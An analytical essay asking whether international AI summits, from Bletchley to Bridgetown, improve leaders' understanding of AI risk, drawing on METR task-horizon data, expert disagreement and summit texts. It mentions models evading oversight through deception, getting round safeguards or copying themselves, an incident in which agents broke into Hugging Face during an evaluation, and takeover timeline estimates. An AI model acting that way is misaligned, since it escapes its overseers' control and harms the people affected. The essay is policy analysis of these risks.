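# Do international AI summits give political leaders a better understanding of AI risk?

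## What an informed leader would know, and how a gathering could teach it

International AI summits bring together political leaders, scientists and the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and governments have named hosts through 2028. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists building knowledge and consensus about the risks among the founding aims. A leader's signature on a summit agreement doesn't show that the leader understands those risks better.

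According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the delegates at Bletchley discussed four kinds of risk: misuse (cyberattacks, biological weapons), abilities that developers did not foresee, systems that slip out of human control, and the harm AI may do as it spreads through society, such as bias and lost jobs. These risks differ enough that a leader can know a lot about job losses without knowing what "losing control" of software would involve.

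### Four levels of understanding

A summit could change a leader's understanding of AI risk at four levels. The lowest is attention, which means raising the issue. Knowledge means stating facts about it correctly, judgement means weighing uncertainty and disagreements among experts, and use means applying that knowledge and judgement in a decision.

Paying attention to AI risk, understanding it and supporting regulation don't always go together. When Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", as quoted in RUSI's commentary, he showed attention. But we can't tell from his statement how likely he thought this was, or whether he could have explained how it might happen. A finance minister might be able to describe a loss-of-control scenario better than half the scientists in the room, put the odds at one in fifty, and still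 vote against a licensing law because she thinks it would hand the market to two companies. The scientists who briefed her may be disappointed, but she is an informed leader. A prime minister might also sign an excellent law that officials drafted, yet be unable to explain any of it.

Alarm and agreement with experts are both poor measures of how well a leader understands AI risk. A frightening film can cause alarm, while good information sometimes makes people less worried. Agreement may only show that the leader liked the person who gave the briefing.

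### What it takes to understand one claim

An aide might tell a leader on the way into a summit that "AI doubles every four months". Similar claims are common. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news report from the British radio station Coast FM, described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Both claims go back to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, but METR did not measure how "good" AI is.

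What doubles is a length of task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, counted in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent six times on each task. Then it fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t, which one can write as

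log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Neither horizon measures how long the AI itself works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The "four months" figure also needs care. The 2025 paper estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said the pace may have quickened since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives four months. If a law takes two years to pass, the horizon would grow about elevenfold in that time at the slower rate and sixty-four-fold at the faster one.

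The success rate also matters. A system that fails half the time is useless for running a power grid but may be good enough for a criminal who can try again. Retrying doesn't always help, though. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A leader might reasonably ask for the horizon at 99% success instead, but nobody has that figure. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explained that it would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. If just 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

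In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This is probably because METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the point where it fails half the time. Once the model completes nearly every task, that point lies beyond the data, where a small change in the fitted curve moves it a long way. METR's November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

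The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not cover the possibility that METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that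 take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A harder objection is that the tasks differ from real work. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside companies is far messier and that AI can handle only much shorter stretches of it. He relies on figures from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That puts the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI a little under two to four hours,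 at a time when METR's chart had passed 16 hours, the most it could measure. Naam seems right about the gap, but a leader who heard only his side would miss that the estimated success rate doubled in seven months.

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is, although optimists and worriers have both claimed it as proof. A leader at the level of attention repeats the slogan. One with knowledge can say that the length of software tasks a model completes half the time has been doubling. One with judgement might ask how far the trend carries over to work that computers can't mark. A leader who used the finding might insist that a new safety law let regulators revise its technical thresholds without going back to parliament.

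### Routes from the meeting to the leader

The obvious way to teach a leader to answer follow-up questions, rather than just repeat a slogan, is a direct briefing, such as a forty-minute meeting between a scientist and a president. To test whether it worked, a researcher would ask the president the same questions before the briefing, just after it and some months later, and would also ask comparable leaders who had not been briefed. Few leaders would take such a test, so the next best evidence is an unscripted answer at a press conference or committee hearing, where the leader has to explain the point without notes. Attendance is not evidence of understanding, and a speech is only weak evidence because somebody else usually wrote it.

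Officials below the leader probably do much of the learning at a summit. A sherpa, the official who prepares a leader for a summit and negotiates its text, may spend months on the declaration, a non-binding statement that governments endorse there. The leader may read it on the plane. Successive drafts that replace a vague sentence with an exact one would be evidence that the government learned, as would briefing papers that explain a concept like the time horizon correctly. To show that the leader learned too, someone would have to trace a point from the sherpa's papers to something the leader said or decided. Officials also take what they know with them when they change jobs.

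A gathering can commission a report, as Bletchley did with the International AI Safety Report. One test of whether leaders learned from it is whether later documents, such as cabinet papers or bills, cite its findings along with their uncertainty. A minister who quotes the worst case without its probability has used the report without learning much from it. Download counts and praise in a communiqué don't show whether leaders understood the report.

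Demonstrations may be the best way to win a leader's attention, but they can easily mislead, even by accident. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and at 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. A host could honestly show either kind of task, and the two choices could leave visitors with opposite impressions. A leader who had learned from the demonstration could say how often the system fails. A stricter test would be to stage a striking demonstration of something the audience already knew AI could do. Their estimates of the risk should not change, and if they did, the audience was reacting out of fear.

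Lasting contacts take longer to show. A minister who met a scientist over dinner at a summit may call her eighteen months later when something goes wrong. The evidence would be calls and appointments between people who had not met before the summit, especially if they stayed in contact after a change of government. This evidence takes years to build up, and few offices publish it.

Each of these tests has to account for what leaders learn from the news. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. A leader who spoke more knowledgeably about AI that autumn might have learned about it from a newspaper. The tests also have to account for who attends, since leaders who care about AI are presumably more likely to go to a summit on it.

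### Experts as a community and as advisers

Political theory offers a reason why the contacts might matter more than the speeches. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) described an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for testing knowledge, and a policy aim. Governments turn to such networks when they do not understand a process or the likely results of their choices, often only after a crisis. The experts explain causes and effects, and leaders use that explanation to work out their own country's interests, sometimes discovering interests they did not know they had. If members of the network then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view can outlast the crisis.

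Haas acknowledged that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. They may also ask for probabilities to put off acting. He reported that earlier studies of scientists' influence on American policy had found only slight and passing effects. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most of the research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, in single case studies. Such studies are a weak basis for predicting how often a new community will succeed.

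Haas asked how experts come to have influence, and Roger Pielke asked what they should do with it. His book *The Honest Broker* describes four roles for experts, and a review in American Scientist retells his example of a visitor who asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" only describes a healthy diet. A "science arbiter" answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and an "honest broker" provides information on all the restaurants so that the visitor can choose. In a later essay, Pielke defines the advocate by the wish to reduce the choices on the table and the broker by the wish to clarify or widen them. He accepts open advocacy but criticises stealth advocates, who present a political preference as though it were a finding. In the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007),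 he warns that advocacy often takes this form.

The two accounts are in tension. Haas's experts are a community partly because they share a policy aim, and he credits them with influence partly because they can tell leaders which options are not viable. This narrows leaders' choices, which is how Pielke defines advocacy. An epistemic community could therefore get governments to adopt its programme without making leaders any better able to judge for themselves. Pielke thinks a lone expert can hardly ever act as an honest broker on a contested subject, because nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases, so he would give the job to committees. For a summit, this makes the choice of guests more important than the quality of any one speaker.

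### What "informed" can mean when experts disagree

Haas also sorted groups partly by whether their knowledge base is consensual or disputed. On his chart, a group with common interests and a disputed knowledge base is an interest group or a social movement. The knowledge base on the size and timing of AI risk is disputed.

The best-known split is between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. He reasons that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Two months earlier LeCun had told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He thinks large language models, the technology behind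 today's chatbots, have no real understanding of the physical world and cannot plan. In his view, human-level AI will therefore need new designs, which people can make safe as they develop them. Both men know the facts, so no briefing will settle the disagreement by giving a leader a missing fact.

AI researchers more broadly are also divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet about two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace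 and colleagues asked instead about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates most of the systems that people now argue about.

Newer evidence has not resolved the disagreement. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and wanted a pause. Thezvi put the odds of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat below even and worried that some people were overreacting. In September 2026, Gebru and Bender dismissed the summer's alarming stories as hype in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*. They traced the hacking incidents to poor security and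 argued that talk of "rogue" models lets companies shift the blame onto their products.

Better access does not necessarily help. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff went inside one of the leading AI companies to judge how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, so a president reading the published version has less to go on than they did. Much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and researchers from both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret it.

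Nobody knows the correct probability of disaster, so a leader can be informed without knowing it. But a leader who believes scientists agree that extinction is coming has the facts wrong, and so does one who believes they agree it is science fiction. A speaker at the opening of the Paris summit told delegates roughly the latter. An informed leader could also explain Hinton's argument and LeCun's in terms each man would accept, and say what evidence would count against each. Years without AI progress on messy, open-ended work would count against the short timelines, while steady gains there would count against LeCun. Two leaders who meet this standard might still put the probability of disaster at 1% and 20%, and one might then regulate while the other does not.

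## What the AI summits put in front of leaders

The organisers of the Bletchley Park summit set aside the first day for technical discussion and the second for heads of government. The published programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists eight roundtables for 1 November 2023. Four covered the kinds of risk that CSIS described, and four covered what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The roundtable on loss of control covered whether and how very advanced AI could escape human oversight, and which tools might detect this. Another covered sudden leaps in ability as models grow, and how to forecast them. On 2 November Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, was to "convene a small group of governments, companies and experts".

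That group was due to meet twice. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a first session for governments and the UN, on priorities for the next five years, and a second in which companies, academics and civil society would join them to discuss testing models before release. Scientists as a group therefore had a place in only one of the two sessions. Neither the Bletchley programme nor the Seoul one gives session times, so we can't tell from them how long a prime minister spent with a scientist, though at Bletchley it can't have been more than part of a day.

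The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on the outcome of the leaders' session, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China is not on the list. Some countries sent deputies, including the United States, which sent Vice President Kamala Harris.

In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) recalls sitting in the closed session with Sunak, Harris, Giorgia Meloni of Italy, Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and the heads of the AI companies. They discussed how to define the point at which a model becomes dangerous, how to bring in countries such as China, whose values AI systems should follow when cultures disagree, and how to check that governments keep their word. These are good questions for people who already know the material,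 but a leader who has never heard of a capability threshold won't learn much from a debate about where to set one. Cuéllar does not report what any of the leaders said.

Cuéllar's article also shows how easily someone can leave a summit with a mistaken idea of what it agreed. He wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed a commitment to test models before release, but none of the four joined the testing statement. He seems to have conflated that statement with the Bletchley Declaration, which all four endorsed and which commits nobody to testing before release. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, ran a think tank whose staff had helped with the summit, and he was writing a week later. A prime minister with many other responsibilities would probably remember less.

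Ministers outside Sunak's group spent much of the second day on other subjects. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they discussed skills, public services, fraud, translation and the threat of deepfakes to elections in three roundtables. One of the roundtables also covered how to identify and evaluate frontier risks quickly.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records some far-reaching suggestions from delegates, including that governments should presume models dangerous until developers prove them safe, test them early in training, and require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. About 150 people attended, and the summary does not attribute these suggestions to anyone, so they are not evidence of what any particular leader understood. The summary also lists a "fragmented and incomplete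 understanding of frontier AI" as a key challenge that participants identified before and during the summit. Their remedy was to commission a scientific report, so the host evidently did not think the two-day summit had been enough.

### What the texts say about losing control

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", partly because nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration gives no probabilities or dates, and contains no indication that experts disagree about how likely catastrophe is. A leader could gain some knowledge from it, in the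 sense used here, but little basis for judgement.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Wording on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | "unintended issues of control", with possible "catastrophic" harm |
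| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None; a "broad range of risks" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Models that evade human oversight by deception, by getting round safeguards, or by copying themselves without permission |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, without the UK and the US | Nothing concrete about AI risk |

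Ministers endorsed the text with the most exact wording in the table. Under that text, a model would pose a severe weapons risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, judged in context and without safeguards. An evaluator could build a test from that description. The ministers hoped that proposals for the thresholds at which such risks become severe would be ready before the Paris summit.

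Governments do seem to have learned something, since "issues of control" became a list of specific behaviours within seven months. But ministers signed the text containing that list, and officials presumably did most of the drafting. The leaders' declaration, issued the day before with far fewer signatories, dropped the word "catastrophic" and did not mention loss of control. That may simply be because heads of government prefer short, agreeable texts.

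The agenda followed the same division. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that leaders met on 21 May for a few of them to report on how they were keeping the promises made at Bletchley. Ministers had the interim scientific report on their agenda the next day. A leader preparing for the first session would have asked officials what their country had done, which is a useful question but one about policy rather than AI.

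### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit had the best collection of scientists. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a computer scientist who attended, reports that some 60 heads of state and other political leaders were there, along with the AI researchers Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li. A president who wanted to hear both sides of the argument about whether AI could cause extinction could have found their best-known advocates in the same city. The leaders' part of the summit included conversations with prominent researchers, but Knott does not say how long these lasted or what they covered.

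Discussion of safety had moved to the edges of the summit. In a RUSI commentary, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes discussion of the finished International AI Safety Report in a back room, and presentations on new security threats in hotels around the city. Knott went to a workshop of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, where speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and wanted to hear more about the report. The summit's final statement didn't mention the report, although governments had commissioned it at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. Knott asked how anything said at the side events could get into what leaders signed.

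Britain and the United States declined to sign, for different reasons. The British government complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. RUSI's commentary cites a *Times* report that the United States had also insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations.

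Whether a country signed is therefore a poor measure of how well its leaders understood AI risk. Britain's refusal is consistent with its government knowing the subject and finding the text thin, and leaders could have learned almost nothing about risk from the statement that fifty-eight countries signed. Vance may have understood the arguments for caution and rejected them, but his speech doesn't show whether he did.

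The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was larger still. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published midway through the week by Chatham House, a British foreign-policy think tank, reported that Indian officials expected 250,000 people, compared with 150 at Bletchley. The organisers built the programme on seven themes, which they called chakras, including science and human capital, and also used the summit to show off Indian models and attract business. Heads of state were due later in the week for closed-door events with technology executives. Chatham House predicted useful conversations but no meaningful agreement on governance, because too many agendas were competing for one platform. The summit did end with a New Delhi Declaration. A summit this large can teach many people about AI, but whether political leaders learn anything from it depends on the closed-door events.

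### Évian, Geneva and Bridgetown

Three meetings outside the series in 2026 put leaders in contact with different people. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation unprecedented. The lunch was about regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The leaders' other talks on AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. They adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for children. The lunch was probably the closest contact that G7 leaders had that year with the people who build frontier AI. However, the guests all had a commercial interest in AI, and the paper mentions no independent scientist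 at the lunch.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, had almost the opposite make-up. All 193 member states could take part, and a panel of 40 scientists presented its first report to the full meeting. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office. In written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Experts who discussed the meeting with Tanner and colleagues later that month were mostly positive, though some found the talks abstract. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI.

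Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, then hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. They expected about 150 people, as at Bletchley, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. The summit left out military uses of AI and negotiated no text, but it issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) summarises the call as an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres separately asked member states to work out, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models.

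Mottley's answers on stage are better evidence of what a leader understands than a declaration is. Someone asked her whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados needed a "kill switch" to disconnect itself from the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and explained that the ability to stop using a product had to be "a condition of the sale". She had clearly thought about what a small country could demand from a large supplier. Her answer doesn't show whether she knew the limits of a kill switch, though a good follow-up question might have. Cutting off access works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded, and it wouldn't stop an agent from attacking the bank from another country.

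Two other appeals were circulating by then. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report, describes a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier AI models, signed by 32 states and the European Commission. It also mentions a call from a summit hosted by President Macron, backed by 17 states and 10 AI developers. Three days later Macron told the Bridgetown meeting by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted access to markets to depend on agreement to its principles. This is a much tougher position than anything in the statement from his own 2025 summit, and the events of the summer of 2026 explain the change at least as well as anything a scientist told him.

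### From three speeches to 135

By the UN's count, three leaders raised AI in 2017 at the General Assembly's high-level week, the annual gathering of presidents and prime ministers in New York. In 2026, 135 leaders brought up concerns about AI, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

This is good evidence of attention but not of understanding, because a president who read out one worried sentence counts the same as one who explained how an evaluation works. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the summits, because almost everything else that might have caused the rise happened between 2017 and 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year before Bletchley. Its agents broke into Hugging Face a couple of months before the 2026 speeches, and Guterres pointed out in Bridgetown that some of the leading developers were themselves sounding the alarm that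 year.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the summit series can't be the whole explanation. If 111 countries had never joined a discussion on AI before July 2026, at most 82 of the UN's 193 members had. Even if the leaders of all 82 raised AI in September, about 50 of the 135 leaders who did so must have come from the other group. Their governments had sent representatives to Geneva that summer, so that gathering may have played a part, rather than the summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi. This estimate depends on Guterres's figure, which may be imprecise.

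A yearly count would be far more useful than two endpoints. If the number jumped in September 2023, before the first summit, ChatGPT would be the more likely cause. A jump among countries that had just attended a summit, but not among similar countries that hadn't, would be stronger evidence that the summits caused it.

### One out of five

Five heads of national governments took part in the leaders' sessions at Bletchley. Sunak and Meloni attended in person, and Fumio Kishida of Japan, Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Lee Hsien Loong of Singapore joined by video. When the New Delhi summit opened 27 months later, only Meloni was still in office. Lee stepped down six days before the Seoul summit. Sunak, who co-chaired that summit, called an election on its second day and lost it in July. Kishida left office that October, and South Korea's constitutional court removed Yoon the following April.

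Five people are too few to estimate a turnover rate, and 2024 was a very bad year for incumbents. Von der Leyen and Guterres, who lead institutions rather than countries, were still in their posts at the time of the New Delhi summit. But turnover after the Paris summit looks similar. Olaf Scholz of Germany and Justin Trudeau of Canada attended in February 2025 and had left office by the end of May.

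When leaders leave office, any knowledge they gained at a summit but did not pass on goes with them. The American vice presidency is the clearest example. Harris attended the closed session at Bletchley, but Vance represented the United States at the next full summit, in Paris. What she learned does not seem to have influenced what he said there, which is unsurprising given that the presidency had changed parties.

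Britain is a more hopeful case, because concern about AI risk survived a change of party. Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley. Labour kept it but renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported that it would stop considering bias and freedom of expression. Peter Kyle, who called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic, served in the Labour government, as did the officials who found the Paris statement too weak on security. The most likely reason the concern survived is that a few hundred people whose jobs did not depend on the election kept working on AI risk, but Kyle might have reached the same view from press coverage.

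The UN now faces this problem too. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after asking governments for a risk framework within a year, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

### Who gets to do the teaching

Complaints that companies had too much influence began before Bletchley opened. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry organisations on the guest list, half of them American. After the summit, the computer scientist Peta Masters worried in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists. In reactions collected by the University of Oxford (2023), another researcher called Bletchley a good start but wanted to broaden the conversation so that the existing technology giants could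 not capture it.

Since then companies have gained closer access to heads of government, through the lunch at Évian and the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 members that the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch in July 2026. The commission brings together the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Its stated priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthy aim that would also open a large market to companies.

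There is a serious case for including companies in the summits. They built the systems and hold most of the evidence about them, some of it unpublished, and only they could have agreed to let governments test their models. In their memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue that the summits also strengthened safety teams inside the companies, because executives knew they would have to show something at the next one. The memo recommends including leading AI companies in the core meetings. Two of its thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, though according to the memo, not every author agrees with every recommendation.

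What leaders learn probably depends less on how many companies attend than on whether anyone present can contradict them. An executive who tells a president that his company's model is nearly as clever as a Nobel laureate may be right, may be trying to raise money, or both. An independent evaluator in the room could tell the president what the model had recently failed at. At Bletchley, the final session at least included a few civil society groups, including Cuéllar's. Judging by the published accounts, the only people at Évian in a position to contradict an executive were rival executives.

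Trade unions and campaign groups had a different objection, that the summit left them out and concentrated on speculative future risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, a review of the first day at Bletchley, reports that many called the summit a "missed opportunity". The guest list did include some of the industry's harshest critics, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and the government consulted academies and trade bodies beforehand. Cuéllar also describes some delegates urging the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs while they worried about catastrophe, so leaders' representatives did hear the objection. However, the consultations took place before the summit and without the heads of government, so they only partly answer the objection.

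By the New Delhi summit, critics were complaining about crowding rather than narrowness. Chatham House reported concerns that the summit was sidelining civil society even though it was the largest gathering ever held on AI. A summit can be both crowded and narrow, because a bigger exhibition hall doesn't admit more people to the closed meetings. And if safety has to compete with seven themes and a trade fair, leaders are less likely to discuss it in the few hours they spend on AI.

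### Separate meetings and a lasting secretariat

Much of this comes from letting each host choose the topics. Britain chose safety, France investment and India development, and each had domestic reasons. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) says that the series still relies on host-driven agendas and a makeshift secretariat, and that this limits its long-term effect on policy. In the 2025 memo, the same group was less critical of the lack of structure. They thought it had helped the summits meet regularly and act quickly, but noted that the first hosts happened to know a lot about AI safety and that later hosts might not.

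Their plan has two tracks. The first would bring together the leading companies and the countries with the most advanced AI to discuss only the most capable systems. The second would be open to many more countries and deal with AI in the public interest, with the host setting the agenda. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts would hold smaller meetings to review new scientific findings and check whether governments had kept earlier promises. A small permanent staff would serve successive hosts, and the previous, current and next host would plan together over several years.

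This would help with turnover, since the permanent staff would remember what the last prime minister had asked. The interim meetings would also give ministers more time with scientists than any summit has, but heads of government would still depend on what their ministers passed on. Another drawback is that Barbados would presumably not qualify for the first track, so Mottley would hear about the opportunities of AI while larger countries discussed its dangers without her. She said in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to share their perspective on the rules that affect them.

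Ó hÉigeartaigh would take safety out of the summits altogether. After the Paris summit, he argued that trying to steer the New Delhi summit back towards Bletchley's goals would only confuse the subjects and dilute the results, and that security risks need separate talks among the countries and experts able to deal with them. Chatham House similarly prefers small expert or regional meetings. Governments could later take the solutions from these meetings to a larger summit. Knott instead wants the safety report at the centre of every summit, and politicians who can take decisions that get "into the technical weeds".

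The choice depends on what a summit is for. If the aim is sound policy, specialists may do better without an audience of presidents, and leaders can approve the result. If the aim is for leaders to understand the risks themselves, moving the science to a separate meeting makes permanent what happened by accident in Paris, where the experts talked to one another in hotels while the politicians were elsewhere. Technical meetings could serve both aims if each ended with an hour for heads of government to question the scientists, but neither memo includes this in its main recommendations.

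## What politicians said after experts briefed them on AI

The leaders of the EU's 27 countries had a chance to question the scientist Geoffrey Hinton about AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, at their first meeting devoted to the subject. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, had invited Hinton and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral.

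Costa's letter of invitation gave the guests different subjects, according to dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026). Mensch would talk about competitiveness and Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. Hinton would cover fundamental rights, the protection of children, democracy, Europe's social model, market concentration, security, and how Europe could help govern advanced AI internationally. Both conversations had to fit into the morning, because the leaders were to discuss what to do over lunch, so Hinton can't have had much more than an hour or two for at least seven subjects.

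### What Hinton planned to tell them

Two days before the meeting, Hinton said publicly what he planned to tell the leaders. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had been "scaring other people" by warning that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. Then he heard Paul Christiano say that it "might happen in the next 18 months". He found this terrifying and planned to tell "a bunch of government leaders" about it on Friday, adding, "we'll see how they react." The Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, relaying a report in *The Telegraph*, includes the same remark.

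The figure was Christiano's. He had opened that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto on the Monday, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a "meaningful risk" within six to twelve months. These are estimates of when AI might seize control, whereas Hinton's eighteen months, as he phrased it, was about when AI might become smarter than people, and either could happen without the other.

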